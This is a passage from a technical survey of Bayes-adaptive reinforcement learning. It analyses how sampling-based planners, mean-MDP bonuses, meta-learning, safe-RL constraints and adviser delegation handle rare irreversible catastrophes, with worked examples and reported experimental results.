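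Pascal and colleagues instead reduce the number of hypotheses. With two states and $n$ actions there are at most $n^2$ possible policies, so they generate random MDPs, group them by their best policy, and average each group into a single hypothesis. Sixteen hypotheses are then enough for the finch, and the managers no longer need the experts. But this averaging would be risky where some hypotheses predict catastrophe. If one MDP in a thousand makes a mistake fatal and the others in its group make it merely wasteful, the averaged hypothesis includes the fatal outcome only as a small chance. The planner can then no longer learn that it is in the fatal MDP, so it can't benefit from a warning.

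A designer also can't infer from such successes that the next problem will be easy. Under the same conjecture, the theorem rules out a general exact planner whose running time stays manageable as problems grow. In large problems, the agent therefore has to use an approximation, such as a planner that samples possible futures. Such a planner is cautious about a trap only if its calculation includes the trap.

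## Approximate Bayes-optimal planners and rare catastrophes

A Bayes-optimal agent weighs each possible loss by its probability, and the approximations that replace exact planning can distort either one.

### Averaging many draws before acting

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, introduced Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP), which simulates many possible futures before each real action. Each simulation draws one hypothesis from the posterior and plays out a future in which that hypothesis is true. The planner stores the returns in a tree that branches on every action and observation. At a point in the tree with history $h$, it tries the action with the highest

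$$Q(h,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}},$$

where $Q$ is the average return from that action so far, $N$ counts simulations and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours actions that few simulations have tried. (This is a form of optimism, but a fatal press in a simulation harms nobody.) Beyond the edge of the tree, a simple rule picks the remaining actions. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return.

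Thompson sampling also starts with a draw from the posterior, but it acts on that draw. With the one-time fatal button at $p=0.6$, a Thompson sampler presses with probability 0.4. Of 1,000 BAMCP simulations that press the button, about 400 return 1 and 600 return 0. The average is close to 0.4, so the BAMCP agent takes the safe action, which is worth 0.5.

Drawing many hypotheses doesn't help if the agent then picks the most attractive one. BOSS, an algorithm analysed in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, merges $K$ draws into one optimistic model, so it presses the button unless every draw is fatal. If each draw is fatal with probability $p$, BOSS presses with probability $1-p^K$. At $p=0.99$ and $K=100$, that is a 63% chance of pressing in a single decision. An agent that averaged the same 100 draws would find the button good in only about one of them and would not press it.

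BAMCP never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree, because the share of simulations reaching a node under each hypothesis already approximates the posterior. Suppose 1,000 simulations tap the ice on the pond. About 900 have drawn thick ice, and 180 of these produce a creak. About 100 have drawn thin ice, and 80 of these produce one. Thin ice therefore accounts for 80 of the 260 simulations with a creak, or 31%, the same posterior as before. This works only if the choice of action in the tree doesn't depend on the hypothesis drawn. Otherwise each simulated walker would cross when the ice was thick and stay on the bank when it was thin. The average return would then be 9, which a real walker could get only by knowing the ice's thickness in advance, whereas tapping first is worth 6.4 before discounting.

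Guez and colleagues also use what they call lazy sampling, in which a simulation draws only the transition probabilities it needs, when it needs them, instead of a whole hypothesis. This made planning 35 times as fast in a maze with 264 states, and made it possible on an infinite grid, where a whole hypothesis would contain infinitely many numbers. Lazy sampling doesn't change the probability of any outcome, so it doesn't make catastrophes rarer in the simulations.

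BAMCP's value estimate provably converges to within a chosen tolerance of the Bayes-optimal value as the number of simulations grows. In the published tests, with between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds to plan each step, BAMCP collected the most reward in all four environments.

| Planner | Double loop | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965 |
| SBOSS (a variant of BOSS) | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671 |
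| BFS3 (another tree search) | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 241 |
| BEB (exploration bonus) | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 185 |

SBOSS did worse when it merged more draws, since each addition made the merged model more optimistic.

### When no simulation contains the danger

The convergence theorem gives no error bound for a limited number of simulations, and a rare catastrophe shows why that matters. A hypothesis with probability 0.001 is absent from 1,000 independent draws with probability

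$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37 .$$

Suppose that the button is fatal under this hypothesis, that a harmless press gains 0.5 over the safe action, and that a fatal press loses 1,000. Pressing is then worth $0.999\times0.5-0.001\times1000\approx-0.5$ relative to staying safe, so a Bayes-optimal agent does not press. If the planner simulates 1,000 presses and one is fatal, its estimate is also about −0.5. But 37% of the time none is fatal, and the planner then estimates a gain of 0.5 and wrongly presses.

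The planner also gets more chances to make this mistake. The agent learns nothing from the safe action, so if it runs a fresh search at every step, it has a 0.99 probability of pressing within ten steps. Redrawing in Thompson sampling causes the same problem, but here more computation helps. With 10,000 simulated presses, the planner presses if it sees four or fewer fatal ones when the expected number is ten, which happens in about 3% of searches. With 100,000, the chance is below one in a million per search.

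These figures assume a fixed number of simulated presses, but BAMCP's tree search determines that number during the search, partly through the constant $c$. The theorem suggests a value above $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. For rewards up to 1 and the experiments' discount factor of 0.95, that means more than 20. Guez and colleagues used 3 throughout. This worked well in their environments, but a problem with losses in the thousands would be much further from the theorem's conditions.

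A designer who knows which hypothesis is dangerous can use importance sampling, which means drawing that hypothesis more often in simulation and reweighting the results to correct for this. If half the simulations draw the fatal hypothesis, each of their results gets a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$, and each of the others gets $0.999/0.5=1.998$. The average is still about −0.5, but with 1,000 simulated presses its typical error is only 0.05, so the planner almost never presses. Importance sampling doesn't help with a danger that the designer has overlooked.

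A planner that rounds its beliefs can ignore a possible catastrophe, however much computation it uses. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* reduces the number of belief states by replacing each belief with a representative within a distance $\delta$. The representatives always include complete certainty in each hypothesis, so with $\delta=0.001$ the planner may round a 0.001 probability of catastrophe to zero. The paper warns that rounding too coarsely can make beliefs converge "prematurely and erroneously". For rewards between 0 and 1, it bounds the lost return at step $h$ of $H$ by $4\delta(H-h)(H-h+1)^2$. With $\delta=0.001$, the bound at the first of 100 steps is 3,960, although no agent can lose more than 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, $\delta$ would have to be about $2.5\times10^{-7}$.

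### A test with poisonous mushrooms

*Better Optimism By Bayes*, by the three researchers who developed BAMCP, comes closest to testing such a planner on dangerous actions. The agent sees the attributes of one mushroom at a time, from a real dataset of 8,124, and may eat it or leave it. The reward is 5 for eating an edible mushroom and −15 for eating a poisonous one. Since 51.8% are edible, eating every mushroom gives an average reward of −4.6, while leaving them all gives 0.

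The agents assumed that mushrooms fall into an unknown number of groups whose members have similar attributes and edibility, which was at best roughly true. Over 150 steps at $\gamma=0.97$, in which an agent could eat at most 75 mushrooms, BAMCP still earned a positive return starting from no data. Thompson sampling did worse with the same model. It improved considerably after seeing 5 or 15 labelled examples, but remained behind BAMCP. A version that kept each draw for about 33 steps did even worse because it reacted more slowly to new evidence.

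A second experiment, with artificial data, shows more clearly why. The agent faced a sequence of tasks, each with three untried arms, and could skip any task. Each arm's reward was 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10, all equally likely at first, for an average of −0.8. In an unfamiliar task, a Thompson sampler draws a positive reward for at least one arm with probability $1-0.6^3=0.784$, and then pulls an arm whose expected reward is negative. BAMCP explored when tasks had enough in common for the results to be useful later, and skipped more tasks when they did not.

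Poison carried a large penalty here, but the agent survived it and could use what it had learned. Poison was also common, so a search with thousands of simulations was very unlikely to miss it. A mushroom that killed one eater in a thousand, ending the run, would be a much harder test.

### Planning with frozen beliefs

An approach that takes less computation is to average all hypotheses into a single ordinary MDP and solve that. Ma and Lee (2025) call this the mean MDP in *EUBRL*. Its transition probabilities and rewards are the mixture's current predictions, which stay fixed while the planner looks ahead. The agent updates its beliefs and solves a new mean MDP after each real step, but its plans don't account for this future learning.

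To see what goes wrong, suppose the agent can press the button repeatedly. A good button gives a reward of 1 at every press, while a fatal one kills the agent at the first press, and all later rewards are 0. The safe action still gives 0.5. Let $p=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, with returns again expressed as average reward per step.

If the agent survives the first press, it knows that the button is good and can press it forever. Pressing is therefore worth

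$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0=0.9 .$$

In the mean MDP, every press kills with probability 0.1, however many the agent has already survived. If $V$ is the value of pressing forever, then

$$V=0.9\,\big[(1-\gamma)+\gamma V\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{0.9\times0.01}{1-0.99\times0.9}\approx 0.083 .$$

The planner treats one unknown but permanent fact as a fresh risk at every press. Pressing once and then switching to the safe action is worth $0.9\times(0.01+0.99\times0.5)=0.4545$, also less than 0.5. The agent therefore never presses and never finds out that its calculation was wrong. It would press only if $p$ were below about 0.0099, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent presses for $p$ up to 0.5.

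Frozen beliefs can also make an agent take too much risk. Suppose a climber has a main rope and a backup from the same batch. With probability 0.1 the batch is faulty and both ropes will break. The first rope's failure would be evidence that the second will break too, but the mean MDP leaves this out. It gives each rope a separate 0.1 chance of breaking, which puts the risk of a fall at 0.01, a tenth of the true figure. If a safe climb gains 0.5 and a fall loses 5, the planner calculates an expected value of 0.445 for the climb, when the correct value is −0.05.

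### What a bonus does to a trap

Mean-MDP planners usually add a bonus for unfamiliar actions so that the agent explores. Older methods add it to the estimated reward. BEB, for example, uses a bonus proportional to $1/(1+n)$ after $n$ observations, counting those implied by the prior. EUBRL instead replaces part of the estimate:

$$r^{\text{EUBRL}}=(1-P_U)\,r_b+P_U\,\mathcal E_b,\qquad P_U=\frac{\mathcal E_b}{\mathcal E_{\max}},$$

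where $r_b$ is the estimated reward for an action and $\mathcal E_b$ measures how uncertain the agent still is about it. Ma and Lee argue that an agent shouldn't rely on reward estimates based on little data.

This is a problem when the estimate predicts a disaster. For an untried action with maximum uncertainty, $P_U$ is 1 and $r_b$ drops out, so the planner assigns the action the same reward whether the agent's prior predicts an immediate reward of +1 or −1,000. If uncertainty falls as $1/\sqrt n$, the planner still ignores half of a predicted loss after four tries. An additive bonus at least keeps the −1,000 in the sum.

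A catastrophe that ends all future reward has its effect through the transition probabilities, which the bonus doesn't change. Let $B$ be the reward that the planner assigns to an untried press of the repeatable button, including any bonus, and suppose the agent knows that death pays 0. Pressing once and then staying safe beats never pressing if

$$0.01B+0.99\,(1-p)\times0.5>0.5,\qquad\text{or}\qquad B>0.5+49.5\,p .$$

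At $p=0.1$, any $B$ above 5.45 makes the agent press, which is the correct choice. At $p=0.6$, the agent should refuse, but it presses if $B$ exceeds 30.2. Setting $B=25.25$ would reproduce the Bayes-optimal choice for every $p$, but we had to know that choice to find this value. At $\gamma=0.9$ the value would be 2.75, and a larger loss would change it again.

If the agent has never seen the state that follows death, that state gets a bonus too. Because the planner treats its uncertainty as fixed, it expects to collect $B$ there at every step forever. Pressing is then worth $B$ whatever the value of $p$, so the agent presses whenever $B$ exceeds 0.5, even at $p=0.99$. The bonus again draws the agent to unknown states, as optimism does, regardless of the probability of death.

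Ma and Lee prove nearly the best possible regret for EUBRL in any finite MDP with discounted rewards and no restarts, so the theorem doesn't exclude traps. But it measures regret at each step from the state the agent has reached:

$$\Delta_t=V^*(s_t)-V^{\pi_t}(s_t).$$

This is the residual regret of Adelman and colleagues under another name, so an agent counts as optimal once it is dead.

In ordinary exploration problems, the bonuses clearly help. Ma and Lee ran 500 trials of 1,000 steps on two standard tasks: a pair of loops and a chain of states in which actions sometimes slip.

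| Planner | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| PSRL | 3,158 | 377 |
| Mean MDP without bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| BEB | 3,430 | 386 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

In both of the paper's harder tasks, the agent can always get back to the start. One task ends each episode after a fixed number of steps, and the other returns the agent to the middle of a chain whenever it reaches either end.

### Particles and learned beliefs

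In large problems, even the posterior is too hard to compute. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to turn the agent's history into an approximate posterior. The method, VariBASeD, then plans with 8 to 32 simulated futures, called particles. After each simulated step, it gives promising particles more weight and resamples, which tends to copy those particles and drop the others.

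De Vries and colleagues tested the method on two small problems over 30 training runs, and they call the results preliminary. In one problem, the agent had six episodes of ten steps to find a hidden goal on an open grid, and using more particles with a longer lookahead clearly improved its performance. In the other, the agent searched for the maximum of an unknown function, and using more particles slightly reduced its performance. The comparison method, a recurrent network without planning, failed to learn, so the experiments provide little evidence about which approach is better.

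A sample with so few particles usually leaves out rare hypotheses. Thirty-two independent draws miss a hypothesis of probability 0.001 about 97% of the time. The planner also looked ahead at most four steps, so it could account for later dangers only through a learned estimate of future value.

The weighting of particles brings another risk. The method gives a reward $R$ a weight of $e^R$. Suppose an action pays 1 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 otherwise. Its average reward is −0.001, so an action that pays 0 is slightly better. If the planner averages $e^R$ over sampled rewards and takes the logarithm, it gets

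$$\log\big(0.999\,e^{1}+0.001\,e^{-1000}\big)\approx0.999 ,$$

and the catastrophe has almost vanished. De Vries and colleagues recommend using the predicted average reward in the exponent, which restores the correct −0.001. The same distortion can return through the transitions, however, if the planner weights each particle by the value of the one next state it happened to sample.

### Objectives that forbid a state

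A designer can also forbid a catastrophe in the objective. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) lets the designer state the task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. Its operators include "always" and "eventually", so it can express a task such as "eventually reach the first goal and then the second, and never enter a forbidden state".

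Their planner translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that records how much of the task the agent has completed. It then runs a version of BAMCP that also stores the automaton's state at each point in the tree. Once the agent enters a forbidden state, no continuation can satisfy the formula, so the search stops there and returns a value of 0. The new planner completed a task with three goals in 99.8% of tests, compared with 7.8% for ordinary BAMCP, which doesn't include the automaton in its tree, after the same amount of training.

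This objective accounts for the probability of a catastrophe but limits how bad it can be. The agent maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula, so dying and failing to finish both count as 0. Suppose the formula requires reaching a goal, and the only way to reach it is to press a button that is fatal with probability 0.99. Pressing reaches the goal 1% of the time and staying put never does, so the optimal policy is to press. If the formula requires only that the agent never enter a forbidden state, the optimal policy is not to press. A "never" requirement makes the agent cautious only if it can still satisfy the rest of the formula safely.

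In the experiments, agents moved on a slippery 10 × 10 grid. On a task with two goals and a forbidden area, the new planner succeeded in 99.4% of tests after 75 training episodes, and a model-free method succeeded in 96.8% after 125. Hau and Abate also tried a more cautious version of the planner that looks one step ahead and switches to its second-best action if the best one is too likely to lead into the forbidden area. During 40 training episodes, this version broke the rule against entering that area 18.7 times on average, compared with 21.5 times without the check. This 13% reduction is only weak evidence that the check helps, because the reported spreads are about 2.6. The check can't detect a trap two steps away, and the second-best action may not be safer.

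Even the cautious agents entered the forbidden area in almost half of their training episodes, and they restarted each time. In the experiments on BAMCP, EUBRL, VariBASeD and the temporal logic planner, the agent can always continue after its worst mistake, so none of these papers tests a planner that cannot restart and can enter a state it can never leave.

### Policies learned from many tasks

Meta-learning does most of the planning in advance. Designers train a neural network on many different tasks, and the network chooses actions from its memory of everything that has happened in the current one. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe the goal as the highest expected return over the distribution $p$ of training tasks. If we ignore periods of free exploration, this is

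$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{\nu\sim p}\big[V^{\pi_\theta}_\nu\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. This is the definition of the Bayes-optimal policy with the training distribution as the prior. A network that is flexible enough and fully trained would therefore act Bayes-optimally without ever calculating a posterior. If 60% of training buttons are fatal, it learns to leave them alone. If fatal buttons sometimes give a warning, it learns how long to wait for one. All the deaths needed to learn this can happen in a simulator.

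The network's caution then depends on what the training tasks contain. If one possible task in 10,000 contains a certain catastrophe, a training set of 1,000 tasks leaves it out with probability 0.90. The policy is then optimal for a prior under which that catastrophe is impossible. The usual final test, described in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, uses new tasks from the same distribution, so a modest number of them will probably miss the catastrophe too. Beck and colleagues note that the mismatch is worse when real tasks fall outside the training distribution. The network's reaction to an unfamiliar danger then depends on how it happens to generalize.

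Including the catastrophe in the training tasks at its true frequency may not be enough. With a loss of 1,000 and a probability of 0.001, the average loss is 1, but the standard deviation across runs is about 32. Estimating the average to within 0.1 takes about 100,000 runs, and nearly all the information comes from the hundred or so that end in catastrophe. Designers can instead put the catastrophe in a tenth of the training tasks, but they then have to multiply the returns from those tasks by 0.01 and the returns from the others by 1.11. Otherwise, the network will learn to treat the catastrophe as a hundred times as likely as it is.

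During training, some designers give the agent a few free episodes at the start of each task and score only the later ones, which encourages it to take more risks, as Beck and colleagues point out. Suppose the agent faces the one-time button at $p=0.99$, with one free episode followed by one that counts. If it presses in the free episode, it learns which kind of button it has and starts the next episode alive. Its expected score is $0.01\times1+0.99\times0.5=0.505$, compared with 0.5 if it never presses. Training therefore rewards the agent for pressing a button that has a 99% chance of being fatal, and without a restart the same policy would almost certainly kill it.

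## Posterior sampling with safety constraints or an adviser

Thompson sampling plans for one sampled hypothesis at a time, which keeps computation low but also makes it dangerous. Two kinds of changes are meant to remove the danger without planning over beliefs. The agent can draw many hypotheses and accept only policies that are safe under all of them, or it can keep the single draw and refer doubtful actions to an adviser.

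### Safe in every sampled model

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take the first approach with an algorithm called SBSRL. They designed it for machines such as robots and cars, whose states are lists of real numbers. The agent learns over episodes, and the environment resets after each one. Every step has a reward and a cost, such as damage from a collision. The expected total cost of each episode must not exceed a limit $d$, from the first episode onwards, while the agent is still learning.

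Before learning starts, the agent draws $M$ complete models of the dynamics from its prior, which is a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions). It keeps these models throughout. After each episode, it works out a range of plausible predictions for every state and action, and if a model's prediction lies outside the range, the agent moves it to the nearest edge. The models are therefore draws from the prior that the data gradually correct, and not fresh draws from the posterior. The agent then chooses its next policy by solving

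$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi,\bar f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\ \text{ for all } m=1,\dots,M,\qquad J_u(\pi,\bar f)\ge e .$$

Here $J_r$, $J_c$ and $J_u$ are the expected totals of reward, cost and uncertainty over an episode, $\bar f$ is the average model, and $f^1,\dots,f^M$ are the sampled models. The safety margin $\Delta$ allows for some error in every sampled model.

The last condition, the exploration constraint, requires the agent's plan to pass through states and actions whose total uncertainty is at least $e$. Other methods add an uncertainty bonus to the reward, and a designer has to find a weight for it that makes the agent explore neither too much nor too little. With a constraint, the agent maximizes reward whenever the best safe policy is informative enough. If no safe policy reaches $e$, the agent has little left to learn safely, so it stops exploring.

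Suppose an SBSRL agent faces the fatal button. If any of its $M$ models predicts that the button is fatal, the agent is not allowed to press it. If a safe test is available, the exploration constraint can make the agent run the test, which a Thompson sampler never does. But the constraint doesn't depend on whether the test's result is worth the fee, so the agent may also pay for tests it doesn't need.

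Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes only that at least one of the $M$ models is within a small distance $\zeta$ of the truth everywhere, and the agent doesn't need to know which one. The policy meets the stricter limit $d-\Delta$ in that model, and its true cost differs from its cost in the model by at most $\Delta$.

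They also prove that exploration ends after finitely many episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the agent can reach safely. To be reachable, a policy must be connected by a continuous path of safe policies to one the agent already knows to be safe. For example, if a bicycle robot is safe when parked and when riding fast but falls over at every speed in between, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will learn to ride.

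The guarantee limits only expected cost, so it allows some accidents. If a crash costs 1,000 and the limit is 1 per episode, a policy may crash once in a thousand episodes on average. The same risk is allowed in every episode, so the chance of at least one crash grows with the number of episodes.

### How many draws are enough

A catastrophic hypothesis with probability 0.05 appears among 30 independent draws with probability

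$$1-0.95^{30}\approx0.79 .$$

A single draw finds the hypothesis only 5% of the time, so 30 draws are a large improvement. The agent needs 90 draws to find it with probability 0.99, and many more if the hypothesis is less probable.

| Probability of the hypothesis | 5 draws | 30 draws | 300 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.79 | almost 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

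The Bayes-optimal threshold for pressing the button depends on the gain and the loss. The agent with 30 draws has a blurred threshold that depends on $M$. It is as likely to press as to refuse when the probability of death is 0.023, whether a fatal press loses 50 or 1,000. With a gain of 0.5, the correct thresholds for these losses are 0.01 and 0.0005. A designer could choose $M$ to fit the loss, and for a loss of 1,000 this would take about 1,400 draws. (The size of the loss does matter in one way: a fatal model counts against a policy only if its expected cost exceeds the limit.)

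It also matters whether the agent keeps its draws. An agent that draws a new set of 30 before every episode has a 21% chance of missing the 0.05 hypothesis each time, and over ten episodes it will miss it at least once with probability 0.91. Thompson sampling has the same redrawing problem. Vignola and colleagues avoid it by keeping the original draws. For designers who prefer fresh draws, they describe increasing the number of draws so that the chance of missing the truth in episode $n$ shrinks like $1/n^2$. The chances then add up to a finite total over all episodes, which the designer can set to, say, 5%. With that total, a hypothesis that stays at 0.05 requires 69 draws in the first episode and 248 in the hundredth.

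These figures are for a hypothesis that an agent can draw exactly. In a continuous system, a draw only has to be close to the truth, but "close" can be very strict. The theorem uses a margin of

$$\Delta=\zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\;\frac{H^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $H$ the length of an episode, $C_{\max}$ the largest cost of a step and $\sigma_w$ the size of the random noise. With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, the margin is $200{,}000\,\zeta$. To keep it below 1, one of the sampled models must match the truth to within five millionths in every state. If a draw does this with probability $q$, then 30 draws are enough for 95% confidence only if $q$ is at least 0.095, and the real $q$ would be far smaller. The paper acknowledges that the theorem can require a large $M$ and reports that far fewer draws were enough in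 practice. The evidence for the safety of small samples is therefore experimental.

### The same draws used optimistically

BOSS, short for "best of sampled set", is an older algorithm that draws several models for the opposite purpose. It is the method that presses the button unless every draw is fatal. *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Li and colleagues, 2012) describes how BOSS merges $K$ sampled MDPs into one. The merged MDP offers $K$ versions of every action, one from each sample, and the planner may choose a different version in each state. The planner can therefore rely on one sample for a safe bridge and on another for a treasure beyond it, even if no sample contains both. The agent draws a new set of samples whenever it has tried an action in a particular state a fixed number of times.

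SBSRL needs enough draws to include a model close to the truth, so that a policy that is safe in all the sampled models is safe in reality. BOSS needs enough to include a model at least as favourable as the truth, so that the planner never underestimates the best policy. Asmuth and colleagues show that, from a given state, 59 draws include such a favourable model with probability at least 0.9. With 30 draws, SBSRL has a 79% chance of not pressing a button whose probability of being fatal is 0.05, and BOSS has the same chance of pressing a button whose probability of being good is 0.05. Drawing more samples makes SBSRL more cautious and BOSS bolder.

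BOSS does well where bold exploration is harmless. In a five-state chain where the agent can always return to the start, it earned 3,657 over 1,000 steps, out of a best possible 3,677, with only five draws and when it knew everything except how often actions slip. When it had to learn each transition separately, it earned 3,003, compared with 3,158 for ordinary Thompson sampling. Guez and colleagues describe BOSS algorithms as robust but prone to exploring too much. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a variant that draws more models when the posterior is more spread out, which saves computation but doesn't change how the agent uses them. The theorem for BOSS compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, so the guarantee can hold even after a fatal press.

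### What SBSRL needs to know beforehand

Vignola and colleagues first tested their algorithm, SBSRL, on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. They used 30 draws and ran each experiment with five random seeds. SBSRL stayed within the safety limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked safety only in the average model broke the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than two versions of an earlier method that spent their first three or five episodes only exploring.

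They then compared three ways of drawing the models. Rewards are negative in these tasks, so values closer to zero are better.

| How the agent draws models | Pendulum reward | Cart and pole reward | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, from the prior | −190.3 | −274.8 | never |
| Anew from the posterior in each episode | −195.6 | −275.1 | slightly, with the cart |
| Anew at every simulated step | −185.5 | −274.8 | never |

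The average violation in the second row was 0.0057, against a limit of 1.5. The reported spread is exactly what would result if one of the five runs exceeded the limit by about 0.03 and the other four stayed within it, so the result is hardly evidence that fresh posterior draws are more dangerous.

The main experiments used the third method, which the theorem doesn't cover. Because this method draws a new model at every step, no error lasts, and the random errors partly cancel over an episode. If the danger comes from one persistent fact, such as brakes that are weaker than the agent thinks, the simulation will seldom show how bad a whole episode could be. The mean MDP had a similar defect when it treated two ropes from one faulty batch as separate risks.

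For larger problems, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks trained on the same data. This version stayed within the limit on five simulated benchmarks, with 25 runs on each. In one of these tasks, five networks were enough, while more networks left a wider safety margin but slightly reduced the reward. The researchers also tested this version on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to drive to a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. Here the limit was on the energy lost in collisions, and it allowed light contact. Over 75 episodes with each of three seeds, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions.

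But before the first of those episodes, the researchers had collected 25,000 steps of real driving with a policy that was safe but slow. The theorem similarly assumes that at least one policy stays below the limit, with some room to spare, under every model the agent considers possible at the start. So somebody must already know a safe way to behave, which an agent without restarts can't learn by experiment.

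Vignola and colleagues accept this. They write that no policy can be certified as safe without prior knowledge, which may come from earlier data or a simulator if the designer can bound the error. This answer is reasonable for a car that people can already drive, but weaker for their simulated benchmarks, where the earlier data came from a policy that may have been unsafe. Part of the dangerous exploration may therefore have happened before SBSRL began. They also name the need for resets as a limitation and leave learning without episodes to future work.

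### Delegating doubtful actions

Kosoy does without both resets and a known safe policy. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent may hand any step to an adviser, who then chooses the action. The agent sees which action the adviser took and what happened. A hypothesis now describes both the environment and how the adviser would behave in it. The algorithm is a variant of PSRL:

1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis and begins to follow the best policy for it.
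2. Before each action, it looks through all the hypotheses it still considers possible. If under any of them the adviser would never take this action in this state, the agent delegates.
3. After each step, it updates the hypotheses by Bayes' rule and discards any whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.
4. If the sampled hypothesis is among those discarded, the agent takes actions that all the remaining hypotheses mark as safe until the interval ends, and delegates where there are none.

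The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value under any hypothesis, and under every hypothesis it must take the best action with probability above some small number $\varepsilon$. It doesn't have to be good at the task. In a bandit without traps, an adviser who picks arms at random satisfies both conditions, and the agent still learns to choose the best arm.

In the fatal-button example, suppose "good" and "fatal" each start with probability one half. When asked, the adviser presses a good button with probability 1/10 and never presses a fatal one. When the agent draws "good", it would press the button itself, but it delegates because the adviser would never press if "fatal" were true. Each time the adviser leaves the button alone, the odds of "good" fall by a tenth. With $\eta=0.01$, the agent discards "good" after 44 such answers and never presses, so a fatal button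 never kills it. If the button is good, the adviser will usually press it within the first ten or so requests, and the agent misses out only if the adviser leaves it alone 44 times in a row, which has a probability of about 1%.

The agent can't keep delegating forever, because each delegation gives it information about which hypothesis is true. Some of the remaining hypotheses predict that the adviser will sometimes take the proposed action, and others predict that it never will, so the adviser's choice helps the agent distinguish between them. With $N$ equally likely hypotheses, the agent can gain at most $\ln N$ nats of information in total, and it gains at least about $\eta\varepsilon$ from each delegation. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$.

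The threshold $\eta$ lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a single far-fetched hypothesis could make the agent delegate the same action indefinitely. But the threshold can make the agent discard the true hypothesis, with probability at most $\eta(N-1)$, which is 9% for ten hypotheses and $\eta=0.01$. Kosoy makes $\eta$ smaller for agents that plan further ahead.

The resulting bound measures regret from the first step, so it would count a fatal mistake in full. If $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the agent's horizon, then

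$$\text{regret}\ \lesssim\ \Big(\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big)^{3/4},\qquad \text{delegations}\ \lesssim\ \Big(\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big)^{1/4},$$

up to factors that don't depend on the horizon. An agent with a horizon 10,000 times as long delegates about ten times as often, and its average regret per step is a tenth as large.

Those other factors are large, though. With ten hypotheses, four actions, an adviser who takes the best action a tenth of the time and ordinary mistakes that do little harm, the factor for regret is about 90, even without an unspecified constant. The bound is then informative only for horizons beyond 64 million steps. It also requires finitely many hypotheses and states, and a horizon fixed in advance. It is a weak practical guarantee, but it shows that an agent can have sublinear regret in an environment with traps and no restarts.

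One objection is that the adviser has to know every trap, so it has already done the hard part. Kosoy replies that this isn't such a strong assumption, because anyone who can perform a task already has the knowledge it requires. That knowledge is hard to pass on because much of it is intuitive and difficult to specify formally, so it is easier to let the agent watch a person act.

This is a good answer for surgery or for controlling a spacecraft, two of Kosoy's examples, but it doesn't help with a danger that no person knows about. The first condition also allows no exceptions. If the adviser in the button example pressed a fatal button by mistake once in a thousand times, 44 delegations would add a 4% risk of death.

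### Catastrophes that somebody has to prevent

The first condition is also a problem when a catastrophe is already approaching. If every step carries some risk of disaster until somebody averts it, any delay permanently loses value. An adviser who never loses long-term value would then have to know the best response already, so the agent would have little to add.

A variant of the algorithm for this case separates dangerous states, where the catastrophe may happen, from safe states, where somebody has averted it. The adviser must meet the original conditions in the safe states, but in the dangerous ones its behaviour is allowed to lose value at a small rate. The regret bound then depends on the rate of catastrophe and on how long the best policy takes to avert it.

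One example is a machine that will explode unless somebody enters a code of $n$ bits. A wrong code sets it off at once, and it may also explode by itself at any step, with probability $n^{-5}$. The adviser recognizes the right code when it sees it but can't find it, and types and deletes bits at random. For $n=30$, trying all the codes would take about a billion steps, enough to expect about 44 spontaneous explosions, so the adviser alone almost certainly fails. The agent has a short list of candidate codes, one for each hypothesis. It can type in a candidate and let the adviser decide whether to enter it. Typing the right code directly would take about 30 steps, with about a one-in-a-million risk of an explosion.

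As $n$ grows, the agent's chance of failure goes to zero, while the adviser's goes to one. So an agent can succeed where its adviser would fail, provided the adviser can recognize a solution and the agent's hypotheses already contain it. But the bound on the agent's risk falls only like $n^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.43 for a 30-bit code and reaches 0.1 only at 10,000 bits.

### Learning from a mentor in any computable environment

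Kosoy's method needs a finite number of states, so that the agent can know which actions the adviser might take in each. Mentee, the agent that avoided the traps in the maze experiment of Cohen and colleagues, works in any computable environment. It has a second set of hypotheses about the mentor's policy. At each step it either defers to the mentor or takes the action with the highest expected return over its posterior. The probability of deferring is

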